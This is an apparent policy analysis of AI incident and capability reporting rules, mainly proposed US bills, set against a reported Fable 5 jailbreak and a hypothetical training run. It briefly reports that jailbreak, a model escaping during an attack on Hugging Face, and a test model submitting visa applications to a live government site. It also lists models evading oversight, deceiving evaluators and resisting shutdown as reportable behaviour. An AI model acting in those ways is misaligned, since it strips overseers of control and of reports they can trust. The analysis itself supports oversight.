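| 9–11 June | Amazon researchers find a way around some of Fable's safeguards and tell Anthropic | Unnamed sources |
| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentions it to White House officials and then to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent | Unnamed sources |
| 12 June, early | Officials spend hours asking Anthropic to withdraw Fable | Unnamed official |
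| 12 June, 1 p.m. | The government gives Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down | Unnamed Anthropic source |
| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposing export controls | Company statement, and a copy seen by Bloomberg |
| 12 June, about 10 p.m. | Users lose access | News reports |
| 26 June | A second letter lets certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 | Official letter |
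| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls | Statements from both sides |

The two sides disagree about how much warning Anthropic had. An official described hours of discussion early on Friday, while a source close to the company told Herrera and Nolan that there had been no sign before the warning that the government saw Fable as a security threat. Both accounts could be partly true, for example if officials asked for a withdrawal without explaining why.

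### What prompted the order

Lutnick's letter cited export laws but didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to Bloomberg's account in the Straits Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. The evidence for a link to Amazon's finding therefore comes from the timing, Anthropic's understanding and unnamed sources. It is fairly strong, because accounts from several sides agree on the main points.

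Companies other than Amazon may also have raised concerns. The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown* describes warnings from several technology executives. Jassy reportedly told Bessent that the cyber abilities of all leading models worried him. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors, so it had little obvious commercial reason to harm Anthropic.

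Officials had other reasons to distrust Anthropic. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the company had added about 50 organisations to the 111 that the government had approved for access to Mythos. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having links to China. According to the same report, the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable's release. A senior official quoted in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) blamed the company's response to the concerns about Fable. The Amazon finding probably set off the order, but officials might have responded less drastically if they had not already distrusted Anthropic.

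Anthropic disputed how serious the finding was. Officials told the company that the jailbreak unlocked dangerous abilities, but Anthropic said they had given it only verbal evidence of a jailbreak that affected a limited range of requests. The company reviewed a demonstration and found that it revealed a few minor flaws that were already known. It added that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without any jailbreak. The government hasn't published its evidence, so outsiders can't determine how serious the finding was.

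No AI reporting law clearly required anyone to tell the government about the jailbreak. It had caused no known injury or serious breach, so it didn't count as an incident under California's or the EU's rules. Under the EU's Code, a provider might have to revise its Model Report if a jailbreak undermined its safety argument, but that report goes to EU regulators. These laws require developers to report, and Amazon hadn't developed the model.

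A capability notice wouldn't have covered it either. US officials already knew that Mythos was very good at hacking, and they had helped test Fable's safeguards before its launch. The new information was evidence that someone could get around those safeguards. A government that relies on safeguards to make a dangerous model acceptable needs to know when they fail, so a law would have to require notices about serious safeguard failures as well as dangerous abilities. It would also have to set a minimum severity. Anthropic argues that every company's safeguards are vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks, so requiring developers to report all of them would overwhelm officials with trivial findings.

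### An export law applied to an AI model

The government used export-control law, which restricts the transfer of sensitive technology abroad. Under the law's usual rules, giving such technology to a foreign national inside the United States also counts as an export. Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign nationals, including those it employed, access to the two models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut the models down for everyone.

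According to Mondaq, the letter relied on two powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets Commerce tell a company that it needs a licence if there is an unacceptable risk of an item reaching military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

Both uses were new. Commerce had never treated an AI model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology. It had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting customers use software remotely was not an export if they didn't receive the underlying technology. Fable's customers had this kind of access. A bill before Congress would give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that some lawmakers think it doesn't have that power yet.

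The order's scope is also hard to justify under the second power, which concerns particular countries. The restrictions covered every foreign national, whether or not they had any connection to a foreign military. Mayer Brown does accept in its analysis that the models' reported abilities give some factual support to the government's concern about foreign intelligence services.

Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal institute LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground", partly because courts have treated published computer code as protected speech. One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order.

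The order gave the government bargaining power, whatever its legal merits. Anthropic's technical staff met officials within days. Over the next two weeks, the company worked with the government on stronger safeguards, which CAISI's researchers tested. Anthropic said the researchers described the safeguards as "extraordinarily strong", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that users regained access the next day.

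Officials thus learned far more about Fable's safeguards after restricting the model than they would have learned beforehand under any reporting law. Lutnick announced that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model, according to Republic World's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*. No US statute sets out a general procedure for approving AI models or specifies what a company must disclose to obtain approval. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a clear statutory process based on technical facts.

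## Bills in Congress that would widen what must be reported

In the summer of 2026, members of Congress introduced several bills that would require developers to tell the federal government about dangerous AI models. The AI Incident Reporting Act (H.R. 9477) would require developers to report some dangerous abilities within seven days, even if nobody had been harmed, but would give officials no new power to stop a model. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would let the Commerce Secretary halt a model's development, but wouldn't require developers to tell the Secretary about test results that might justify a halt. Neither of these two bills had become law by the start of December.

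### Proposals from 2024

Croxton, Robusto and colleagues (2024), in *Message Incoming*, asked what an AI company would do if it found a new dangerous capability in its model. It might tell the world, notify the government in confidence, or quietly fix the problem before release. They proposed a national reporting hub, costing an estimated $10–25 million a year, that would collect reports of both hazards and actual harm. Its scope explicitly included dangerous capabilities, such as help with chemical or biological weapons. Other proposals that year focused on telling the government about "dual-use" capabilities, which are useful for both legitimate work and attacks.

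Reporting to the hub would have been voluntary. Croxton and colleagues wanted the National Institute of Standards and Technology to run it because the institute sets standards but doesn't enforce them. They compared this to NASA, which runs a confidential reporting system for the US aviation regulator. They argued that companies would take part because reporting builds public trust and earns favour with enforcement agencies. Those seem weak reasons for a company to report a finding that could delay a valuable product. H.R. 9477 would make reporting compulsory, but it keeps the idea that officials should mostly not use a report against the company that sent it.

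### What the AI Incident Reporting Act covers

Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) on 25 June, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). The bill contains no compute threshold. It would instead give the Commerce Secretary 180 days to set "capability or other thresholds" and designate the covered models and developers. The Secretary would have to give particular weight to whether a model can do the things the bill makes reportable.

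This is circular because Commerce would need to know what a model can do before deciding whether the law covers it, but the developer wouldn't have to report the model's abilities until Commerce had decided. If Commerce designated models by name, a model in training might not be covered until officials heard about it. Commerce could avoid the problem by designating a whole class, such as every model trained with more than 10^26 operations, which the words "or other thresholds" allow.

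A developer would have to report within seven days of when it "knows, or reasonably believes" that any of the following has occurred.

| Clause | What the developer must report | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| A | A model trying to evade oversight, deceive its evaluators or operators, get around safeguards, resist shutdown or gain unauthorised access | Excludes some behaviour in tests designed to elicit it |
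| B | Theft of model weights, attempted theft, or a model trying to copy its own weights out | An attempted theft must have had a credible prospect of success |
| C | Abilities that could materially help cyberattacks on important software or infrastructure | They could pose serious risks to national security or public safety |
| D | Evidence that a model can greatly speed up or automate AI research | The model showed this "when unprompted", and the developer believes the implications could be serious |
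| E | Abilities that could materially help people make or use chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons | The people would otherwise lack such abilities, and the risks could be serious |
| F | Near misses involving any of the above | Something other than the developer's own safeguards prevented the harm |
| G | Anything else that Commerce adds by regulation | It relates to serious harm to national security or public safety |

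Clauses C and E would require developers to report a dangerous capability even if nobody has used it in an attack and the model hasn't been released. If evaluators found halfway through training that a covered model could guide a novice through making a biological weapon, the developer would have a week to tell the Commerce Department. The same finding would not count as an incident under California's SB 53.

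Clause C would probably have applied to Astra. The clause covers abilities that could materially help attackers, a lower bar than the Critical level, and OpenAI's tests had already shown a large improvement over earlier models. OpenAI said on 7 August that it couldn't rule out the Critical level, but didn't say it believed Astra had reached it. If the seven days ran from 6 August, the report would have been due by 13 August, three weeks before release.

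The word "unprompted" makes clause D much harder to apply. Language models normally act in response to a prompt, so on a strict reading the clause would cover almost nothing. It would exclude, for example, a model that sped up AI research by halving a training program's running time, if an engineer had asked it to make the program faster. On a looser reading, the model need only have worked without close direction, for instance by choosing its own experiments after receiving a broad goal. Moran's press release, as reprinted in the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*, supports the looser reading because it refers to evidence that a model can "autonomously accelerate" the development of more powerful systems. But a court would start from the word in the bill, and "unprompted" doesn't mean "autonomous". Even the looser reading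 wouldn't cover a model that made researchers far more productive while they directed every step.

Clause A is broad because it sets no minimum severity and, unlike California's law, does not require that deception materially increase the risk of a catastrophe. A coding agent that tries to open a folder it has no permission to use has arguably tried to gain unauthorised access, and a large developer might see this many times a day. Commerce would have to minimise "undue reporting burden" in its regulations. Without a minimum severity, serious cases could be hard to find among trivial ones.

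The exclusion for tests in clause A is narrower than California's. It applies only if the evaluation was designed to elicit the behaviour and was the sole cause of it, the model wasn't in production use, and the behaviour doesn't indicate that the model would act similarly once deployed. If evaluators build a scenario in which a model lies about its actions, and conclude that it would probably lie to customers in a similar situation, the developer would have to report this under H.R. 9477 but not under SB 53. However, the developer itself judges whether the model would act similarly once deployed, and it's easy to dismiss behaviour in an invented scenario as a product of the scenario.

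The near-miss clause comes closest to covering a failed safeguard, such as the jailbreak that Amazon's researchers reportedly found in Fable 5. Arguably, only the researchers' good intentions prevented harm in that case, and the bill lists a user's lack of intent among the lucky circumstances that don't excuse a developer from reporting. But the clause also requires that serious harm was "reasonably likely", and Anthropic maintained that the jailbreak revealed only minor, already known flaws.

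### When does an ability "occur"?

H.R. 9477 lists both theft and model abilities as "reportable activity". The seven-day reporting period starts when the developer knows or reasonably believes that the activity "has occurred". That wording suits a theft, which happens on a particular day, but an ability could be said to have occurred when the model acquires it, when the model shows it in a test, or when somebody uses it.

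The least convincing of the three readings is that somebody must use the ability before the developer has to report it, which would turn the capability notice back into an incident report. Clauses C and E cover abilities that "could" help an attacker, and another provision requires a report to describe the relevant "incident, behavior, or capability" and give the date the developer discovered the information. The drafters evidently expected discovery to matter, but a company that wanted to wait could still cite the word "occurred" in its defence.

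It is also unclear when a developer must report an ability that improves gradually, because the bill sets no score that triggers a report. Suppose a model in training can exploit 20% of the flaws in a test set in March, 40% in April and 60% in May. One company might report in April and another in May, and both could claim to be acting reasonably. Commerce must "clearly describe" what developers have to report, so it could name tests and scores, but it would have to keep updating them as models and tests changed.

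The bill also does not specify whether a developer must report the same ability again for each new model. It ties the activity to "a covered model", which suggests that every model needs its own report. If a company had already reported that its last five models could help hackers, officials would learn little from a sixth such report unless it explained what had changed.

A simpler wording would remove most of the doubt by starting the seven days when the developer has reasonable grounds to believe that a covered model has a listed ability, whether or not anyone has used it.

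### No duty to test

H.R. 9477 would require developers to report what they know or reasonably believe, but not to investigate. As under the 2023 executive order, a company that never tested for an ability would probably have nothing to report about it. The words "reasonably believes" narrow this gap slightly, because if outside researchers sent the company strong evidence that its model could help make a pathogen, the company couldn't ignore that evidence merely because its own staff had run no tests.

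To check whether companies had reported what they knew, Commerce could subpoena witnesses and documents, inspect records and order a company to hand over anything it had left out. These powers might uncover a hidden test result, but they are for enforcing the reporting duty, so Commerce probably could not use them to order a new test. The Secretary could also issue regulations "necessary to carry out" the law, and might argue that these can require tests because nobody can report on weapons abilities without testing for them. A developer would reply that Congress could have required tests in the law but did not do so.

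Senator Mark Warner's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* relies less on the developer's own tests, because officials could test the model themselves. A company would have to give the National Security Agency's AI security centre access to a frontier model, including its weights, at least 21 days before release. For Astra, access would have been due by 13 August, the same day as the report under H.R. 9477. A company that kept a model for its own research would not have to provide access, because the requirement applies only to models that are released. The bill also includes a public database of AI safety and security incidents, to which companies would contribute voluntarily.

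### What officials could do with a report

H.R. 9477 would bar anyone from using a report as evidence against the developer that submitted it, in court or before an agency. It would also bar federal, state and local governments from using the information to regulate the developer or bring an enforcement action against it. Reports would be exempt from public records requests.

These limits are meant to encourage candour, since a company that expects an honest report to lead to a lawsuit will keep the report as short and vague as it can. But the case for protection is weaker here than it was for the 2024 hub. Reporting to the hub would have been voluntary, so companies needed an incentive to do it. Under H.R. 9477, a company that does not report risks a penalty of up to $2 million a day.

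The bill has three exceptions. Commerce could use a report to enforce the reporting duty, and a company would remain liable for its conduct if the evidence came from another source. The most important exception would let Commerce or another agency use a report to "respond to, mitigate, or prevent a risk" to national security or public safety.

Suppose a report shows that a model in training can help design a pathogen, and the government wants the training to stop. An order to stop would both regulate the developer and prevent a risk. Under the bill, the restrictions may not limit the use of reports for prevention, so the exception should prevail. However, the bill doesn't authorise such an order, so officials would have to rely on another law, as they did with export controls in June.

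If the company defied the order, the government would have to sue, and the company would object that its report can't be used in a civil action against it. The exception probably covers the lawsuit too, since an order that officials can't enforce in court would prevent very little. But the text is ambiguous, and a judge might disagree.

Officials would face less legal doubt if they took milder steps, such as warning the owners of vulnerable computer systems, briefing the intelligence agencies or asking the company to wait. State officials would have less freedom because the bill defines an "agency" as a federal body. If a report reached California's Attorney General, the ban on using it to regulate the developer would apply without the exception for preventing risks.

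In the Gladewater Mirror's reprint, Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, praises the bill for giving the government a reliable view of dangerous capabilities "without dictating how companies innovate". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, another supporter, argues that leaders need to identify risks before they become bigger threats. If companies run the tests, the bill would help leaders do that better than any US law now in force. The Secretary of Commerce would also have to tell congressional leaders within 48 hours about any report of an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm.

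### The FRONTIER Act's definition of an incident

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. It grew out of their 269-page draft, the Great American AI Act, released on 4 June. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) explains that they split the draft into separate bills because it would otherwise have had to go through as many as eight committees. FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports that the draft would have required large developers to report critical safety incidents. The FRONTIER Act would extend this duty to every developer that has started training a model above 10^26 operations, whatever the developer's revenue.

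The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the same four kinds of incident as SB 53 but drops the requirement of death or injury from two of them: unauthorised access to a model's weights and loss of control of a model. A developer would have 72 hours to report an incident after learning facts that support a reasonable belief that it has occurred. If an incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would have 24 hours to tell a law enforcement agency.

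The attack on Hugging Face would very likely have counted as a loss of control, although the bill doesn't define the term. If OpenAI first had the necessary facts on 20 July, its report would have been due on 23 July, the day the bill was introduced.

These changes cover the stolen weights and the escaped model, but a test showing that a model could help build a weapon still doesn't count as an incident. The FRONTIER Act would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who could receive such results, while the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders. Whether a developer must report a result to either official would depend on the developer's size and on what an outside verifier concludes.

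### Could a test result reach the Commerce Secretary?

A developer would count as "large" if it had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the previous 36 months. At least every three months, or on another schedule that the Under Secretary accepts, large developers would have to send the Under Secretary a summary of "an assessment" of catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. Unlike California's law, this wording seems to require an assessment for each summary, which would be an improvement. But a developer could still wait up to three months to report an alarming result.

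The sponsors describe a wider duty than the bill imposes. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says that large developers must report catastrophic risk arising from their models, "including internal use". The bill requires the Under Secretary to create a confidential channel for such reports, but the only report developers must send through it is the periodic summary on internal use. As in California, a result about a model still in training could fall outside this requirement.

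Developers would also publish the results of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release a model. If a company redacted anything, it would have to give the Under Secretary the full version, which California doesn't require. Officials would learn more than they do now, but only once the model was ready for release.

The government would get information fastest through an independent verification organisation, a private body that Commerce would license to assess how well a company controls catastrophic risks. Only "very large" developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over 36 months, would have to hire one. The verifier could see unredacted records and interview staff, and it would report to the Under Secretary at least every six months. It would have seven days to send an extra report if it concluded, based on "emergent model capabilities"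 or other new information, that its earlier approval no longer held.

If the verifier determined that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours. This is the only provision in the bill that requires a warning to go directly to the official who can stop the model. But the 72 hours start when the verifier makes its determination, and the developer must provide information only "upon request". Suppose the company's testers find a dangerous ability on 1 March, and the verifier asks for recent results on 1 April and reaches its conclusion on 15 April. The verifier would have until 18 April to tell the Secretary, 48 days after the company's staff knew.

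A finding might also not qualify for referral, because the verifier must first decide that the developer's safeguards are inadequate. The bill defines adequacy by whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model with a severe weapons capability could therefore pass if the verifier thought its benefits to medicine outweighed that risk. Two competent verifiers could easily disagree about this.

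The verifier must then decide whether the risk is "imminent". The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk unusually loosely, as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Read literally, this definition covers a risk that exists now even if no disaster is close, so a newly discovered weapons capability could qualify immediately. A company would argue that "imminent" must keep some of its ordinary meaning. The sponsors could settle the question by stating that a dangerous capability can be an imminent risk before anyone tries to use it.

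The route would also take time to open, because Commerce would have 180 days to write the licensing rules and very large developers would have up to a year after the first licence to hire a verifier. If Congress passed the bill on 1 January 2027 and Commerce used its full 180 days, those developers could wait until at least the middle of 2028 to hire one. Smaller frontier developers would never need a verifier. The Under Secretary would have to read their incident reports, but the bill doesn't require anyone to pass a report to the Secretary. An alarming report would probably reach the Secretary anyway, because the two officials work in the same department and the Secretary appoints the Under Secretary.

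### Emergency orders

The emergency power includes every action needed for a halt triggered by a model's capabilities. The Secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use. An order would also apply to modified versions and to later models trained largely on the model's outputs, so a company couldn't avoid it by distilling the model into a new one.

The Secretary could first issue an order based on a preliminary determination. It would last at most 45 days, and the company would normally get a chance to fix the problem beforehand. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only by making new findings. The company could demand a hearing where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could later challenge a final order in federal court in Washington. Defying an order could cost $10 million a day, and people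 who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

The bill would make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model on the ground that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. This is partly a response to improvised actions like the government's June order against Anthropic, although the bill might not have prevented that order. Officials could have said they were acting because of foreign intelligence services, not fear of an imminent catastrophe. And if the jailbreak was as limited as Anthropic claimed, the Secretary couldn't have used the new power, because it would have been hard to show a risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

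The FRONTIER Act therefore has the opposite weakness to Moran's bill, because officials would have a clear power to stop a training run but might not learn of the reason to use it. The two bills could work well together. Under H.R. 9477, Commerce would receive a capability notice within seven days, and the exception for preventing risks should allow the Secretary to rely on that notice when issuing an emergency order.

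### The dispute over state laws

Much of the opposition to the Obernolte–Trahan approach concerns its effect on the states. Critics object that the June draft would have stopped states from passing stronger safety rules, according to Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal*. Supporters want one national standard. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who co-sponsored the draft, argued in a statement quoted by FedScoop that 50 different state laws would make it harder for American companies to compete while doing little for consumers.

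The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in three areas, including incident reporting. Trahan's office says the clause is aimed at the laws in California, New York and Illinois. The bill defines incident reporting to include any event in training or evaluation that bears on a model's potential to cause catastrophic harm, which is broad enough to cover a dangerous test result. As introduced, the bill would therefore stop California from requiring capability notices but would not itself require them nationally.

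Trahan has since moved closer to the critics' position. On 19 November she outlined revisions that would keep state laws that are more protective than the federal one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026) adds that the revisions would expand independent verification and let officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards. The full text hadn't appeared by late November.

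The bill would let the Under Secretary of Commerce raise the 10^26 threshold but not lower it. If developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computation, only Congress could extend the law to those models.

### The AI Kill Switch Act and Anthropic's draft

Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) with Moran on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. The bill would require companies to keep the technical ability to stop their systems, cut off users and shut down completely. The Department of Homeland Security could order anything from a slowdown to a full shutdown after consulting Commerce and intelligence officials. *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) lists several AI safety groups as supporters, including Americans for Responsible Innovation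 and ControlAI. Beall compared the measure to brakes, which he said let cars go fast. The Trump administration has argued more generally that heavy restrictions could make the United States less competitive in AI.

The bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. At the 2024 prices that Heim and Koessler used, $100 million would buy about 1.4 × 10^26 operations. As prices fall, the same amount would buy more computation, so the bill would leave out increasingly large training runs.

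Companies would have to report incidents to Homeland Security within 15 days and preserve evidence such as model weights and records of the system's activity. But Broadband Breakfast notes that the bill covers only incidents that happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" and involve a system the company offers to others. This excludes the results of dangerous-capability tests. It may also exclude the attack on Hugging Face that prompted the bill, because the attack began in a test of a model OpenAI hadn't released. The shutdown power would then be hard to use early, when a test is often the only evidence of danger.

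CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, citing Politico, describes a draft bill from Anthropic that would require developers to test their models and have independent evaluators assess them. An evaluator that found an imminent risk of a catastrophe would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of completing its assessment. The risk would have to be of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading control.

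Under the draft, Commerce couldn't stop the model on its own authority. It would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, and no other part of the government could suspend a model's development or use. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that limit because it had to withdraw its own models in June without such a hearing. Charlie Bullock, the LawAI researcher who had questioned the June order, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. One likely reason is that the draft requires a judge's order, while the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary act first and defend the decision later.

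The draft's duty to test would fill the largest gap in H.R. 9477. However, an evaluator would have to warn Commerce only about risks it judged imminent. A model that could help a skilled biologist today, and might help a novice after another month of training, could fall short of that standard, even though a warning at that stage would leave the most time to act.

### The White House demand, and the bills' prospects

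The White House has started asking for incident reports without waiting for Congress. In October, Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to a live State Department website after a practice form failed to load. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the administration's new Super Intelligence Force responded by announcing that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a process. No statute penalises companies for ignoring this demand, which covers incidents but not abilities discovered in tests.

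The four main proposals stood as follows in the last available accounts before December.

| Proposal | Ordinary reporting deadline | Who could order a halt | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Reporting Act (H.R. 9477) | 7 days | Nobody, under this bill | Introduced in the House in June |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | 72 hours | Commerce Secretary | In the House Energy and Commerce Committee; revised text promised |
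| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | 15 days | Department of Homeland Security | In the House Homeland Security Committee |
| Anthropic's draft | 72 hours, for outside evaluators | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | Pitched to lawmakers in October |

At a broadband industry conference in September, Obernolte said he hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November. According to Saxena, he added that the separate parts of the original draft could be combined into one bill eligible for a floor vote in December. Lieu also wants his bill passed before this Congress ends. The new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed by then.

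*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) says Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They may prefer to write stronger rules next year rather than accept a compromise now. Lieu, who joins the House leadership in January, is drafting a testing, auditing and disclosure bill that would let states go further. Combining a duty to test with H.R. 9477's list of reportable abilities would give Commerce much better information than either would alone. But President Trump can veto whatever Congress passes, and Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) says divided government makes the scope and timing of any AI law uncertain.

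## One training run under each regime

A hypothetical company plans to train a new model using 3 × 10^26 FLOP over 120 days, or 2.5 × 10^24 a day, starting on 1 February 2027. The company is very large, already sells frontier models in Europe and the United States, and has staff working on the new model in California, New York and Illinois.

- **Day 4 (4 February):** the run reaches 10^25 FLOP.
- **Day 40 (12 March):** the run reaches 10^26.
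- **Day 60 (1 April):** at 1.5 × 10^26, an internal test shows that the model can break into well-defended computer systems without human help. This exceeds the company's own cyber threshold, but the test harms nobody.
- **Day 120 (31 May):** training ends.
- **Day 125 (5 June):** employees start using the model for research.
- **Day 180 (30 July):** the company releases the model.

After the test, the company adds safeguards and carries on training.

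### Assumptions

Several answers depend on facts that the legal texts leave open, so assume the following.

- **EU:** The company has signed the Code of Practice and finishes estimating the run's compute on 18 January. Using the model for research doesn't count as putting it on the market.
- **States:** The company sends its internal-use summaries on the first day of each calendar quarter. It assesses the risks of internal use before day 125.
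- **H.R. 9477:** The bill is law, and the Commerce Department has designated every model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The new model is therefore covered from day 40.
- **H.R. 9925:** The bill is law and all its duties have started. The company has hired a licensed verifier, which last reported on 1 January.
- **The revoked US order:** Executive Order 14110 is still in force, along with the quarterly timetable that Commerce proposed in 2024. Commerce sends its questions on the day each notification arrives.

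The start dates in Illinois are less certain. The engrossed text of the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the final law, postpones only the safety framework and the audit to January 2028. We assume the other duties start in January 2027. If they also start in 2028, Illinois would receive only a disclosure statement during this run.

### What is due, and when

| Day | Regime | What is due | Who receives it | Does it cover the day-60 result? |
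|---|---|---|---|---|
| 109 days before the start | Revoked US order | First quarterly notification | Bureau of Industry and Security | No |
| Before day 1 | New York, Illinois, H.R. 9925 | Disclosure statement | Department of Financial Services; Illinois emergency management agency; Under Secretary of Commerce | No |
| 1 | EU | Compute notice | European Commission | No |
| 67 | H.R. 9477 | Capability notice | Commerce Secretary | Yes |
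| 104 | Revoked US order | Answers to the bureau's questions | Bureau of Industry and Security | Yes |
| 151 | H.R. 9925 | Verifier's six-monthly report, at the latest | Under Secretary of Commerce | Yes, if the verifier has seen it |
| 151 | California, New York, Illinois, H.R. 9925 | Internal-use summary | Cal OES; the three recipients of disclosure statements | Perhaps |
| 180 | California, New York, Illinois, H.R. 9925 | Release report | The public; under H.R. 9925 the Under Secretary also gets any redacted text | Yes, at least in summary |
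| 180, or 201 for the full results | EU | Model Report | AI Office | Yes |

The run crosses compute thresholds on day 4 and day 40, but neither crossing starts a reporting deadline. The Commission already has its notice by day 4, because the company's two weeks to notify began when it finished its estimate. A company that finished the estimate on 31 January would have until 14 February, when the run would already be at 3.5 × 10^25. On day 40, the model has used enough computation to count as a frontier model in the three states, but the company's status doesn't change because it was already a frontier developer before this run began.

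Officials would have received the test result sooner under the revoked order than under the EU's rules or any of the state laws. The notification of 15 April falls two weeks after the test, and the company's answers are due on 15 May, 16 days before training ends. This timing is partly luck, because if the testers had discovered the result on 16 May, the company could have waited until 14 August to report it, 15 days after release.

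Internal-use summaries are due in all three states on 1 April, the day of the test, but the company can leave the result out. Nobody uses the model for work until day 125, so its risks don't yet come from internal use. When the next summaries are due on 1 July, employees have been using the model for 26 days, but the company still chooses how much to include.

California lets a developer set its own reporting schedule, provided that it is reasonable, and this could delay the summary further. A developer that reported every May and November would send its next summary on 1 November (day 274), long after release. The amending bill from the New York State Senate (2026) requires the state to agree to any such schedule, so New York could simply refuse, while California would have to argue that the schedule was unreasonable.

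Under H.R. 9477, a U.S. House bill, the company must report by 8 April, with 53 days of training left. The bill also requires supplemental reports when important information emerges, so the company should tell the Commerce Department if the model's hacking ability improves further by day 120. If Commerce instead designated models by name and didn't add this one until its release, the report would be due on day 187, 120 days later than in the table.

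Under H.R. 9925, the verifier could report before day 151. If it asked for recent test results on day 75 and concluded on day 85 that its earlier approval no longer held, it would have to tell the Under Secretary by day 92. The verifier's lead partner must certify that each six-monthly report omits nothing material, so a verifier that knew about the day-60 result could hardly leave it out.

### Does it matter what kind of hacking the model can do?

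The result in this example concerns attacks that the model carries out alone. If the test had instead shown that the model makes skilled human hackers ten times faster, the company could argue that the three state laws don't require it to mention the result even at release.

Both the summaries and the release reports depend on the definition of catastrophic risk. In AGORA's copy of the California statute, that definition includes cyberattacks only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight, and New York and Illinois use the same wording. An ability that makes human attackers far more dangerous could therefore exceed a company's own threshold and still fall outside the definition.

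The U.S. House text of H.R. 9925 adds cyber weapons to the kinds of weapon a model might help with. H.R. 9477 and the EU's Code also cover help for human attackers. The states should add a few words to their definitions to close this gap, since many people who misuse a model will be directing it themselves.

### What the regimes share

None of the EU or state rules sets a deadline that starts with the test on day 60. The earlier notices give the company's identity or the size of the run. The later ones are due because a quarter has ended or the company is releasing the model, and would be due on the same days if the test had gone well.

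Every regime also relies heavily on the company having run the test. The EU's rules are the strongest here, because skipping an important cyber test would probably breach the provider's duty to evaluate its model. However, the AI Office might not notice until it received the Model Report.

None of the EU or state rules names the federal government as a recipient. On day 180, federal officials can read the public release report, as anyone can. New York may pass an internal-use summary to other government bodies, so a federal agency could see one shortly after day 151. California's statute expressly allows the state to forward incident reports and employees' disclosures but doesn't mention forwarding these summaries.

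Officials also have different powers to get the result sooner. The AI Office knows about the run from day 1 and could ask for test results at any time. Under H.R. 9925, the Under Secretary could order an extra assessment whenever one was needed to monitor a significant change in risk. New York's responsible office can consider additional reporting requirements by regulation if they would serve safety and transparency, so it might be able to require capability notices without a new statute. A developer could challenge such a rule as going beyond the law's purpose. SB 53 gives Cal OES no comparable power.

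### The company never releases the model

Suppose the company decides on day 170 to keep the model for its own research. The release reports in the three states and the EU's Model Report are no longer due. The Commission has known about the run since day 1, but no deadline requires the company to send it the cyber result. If the company had planned from the beginning never to market the model, it wouldn't have had to send the Commission a compute notice either.

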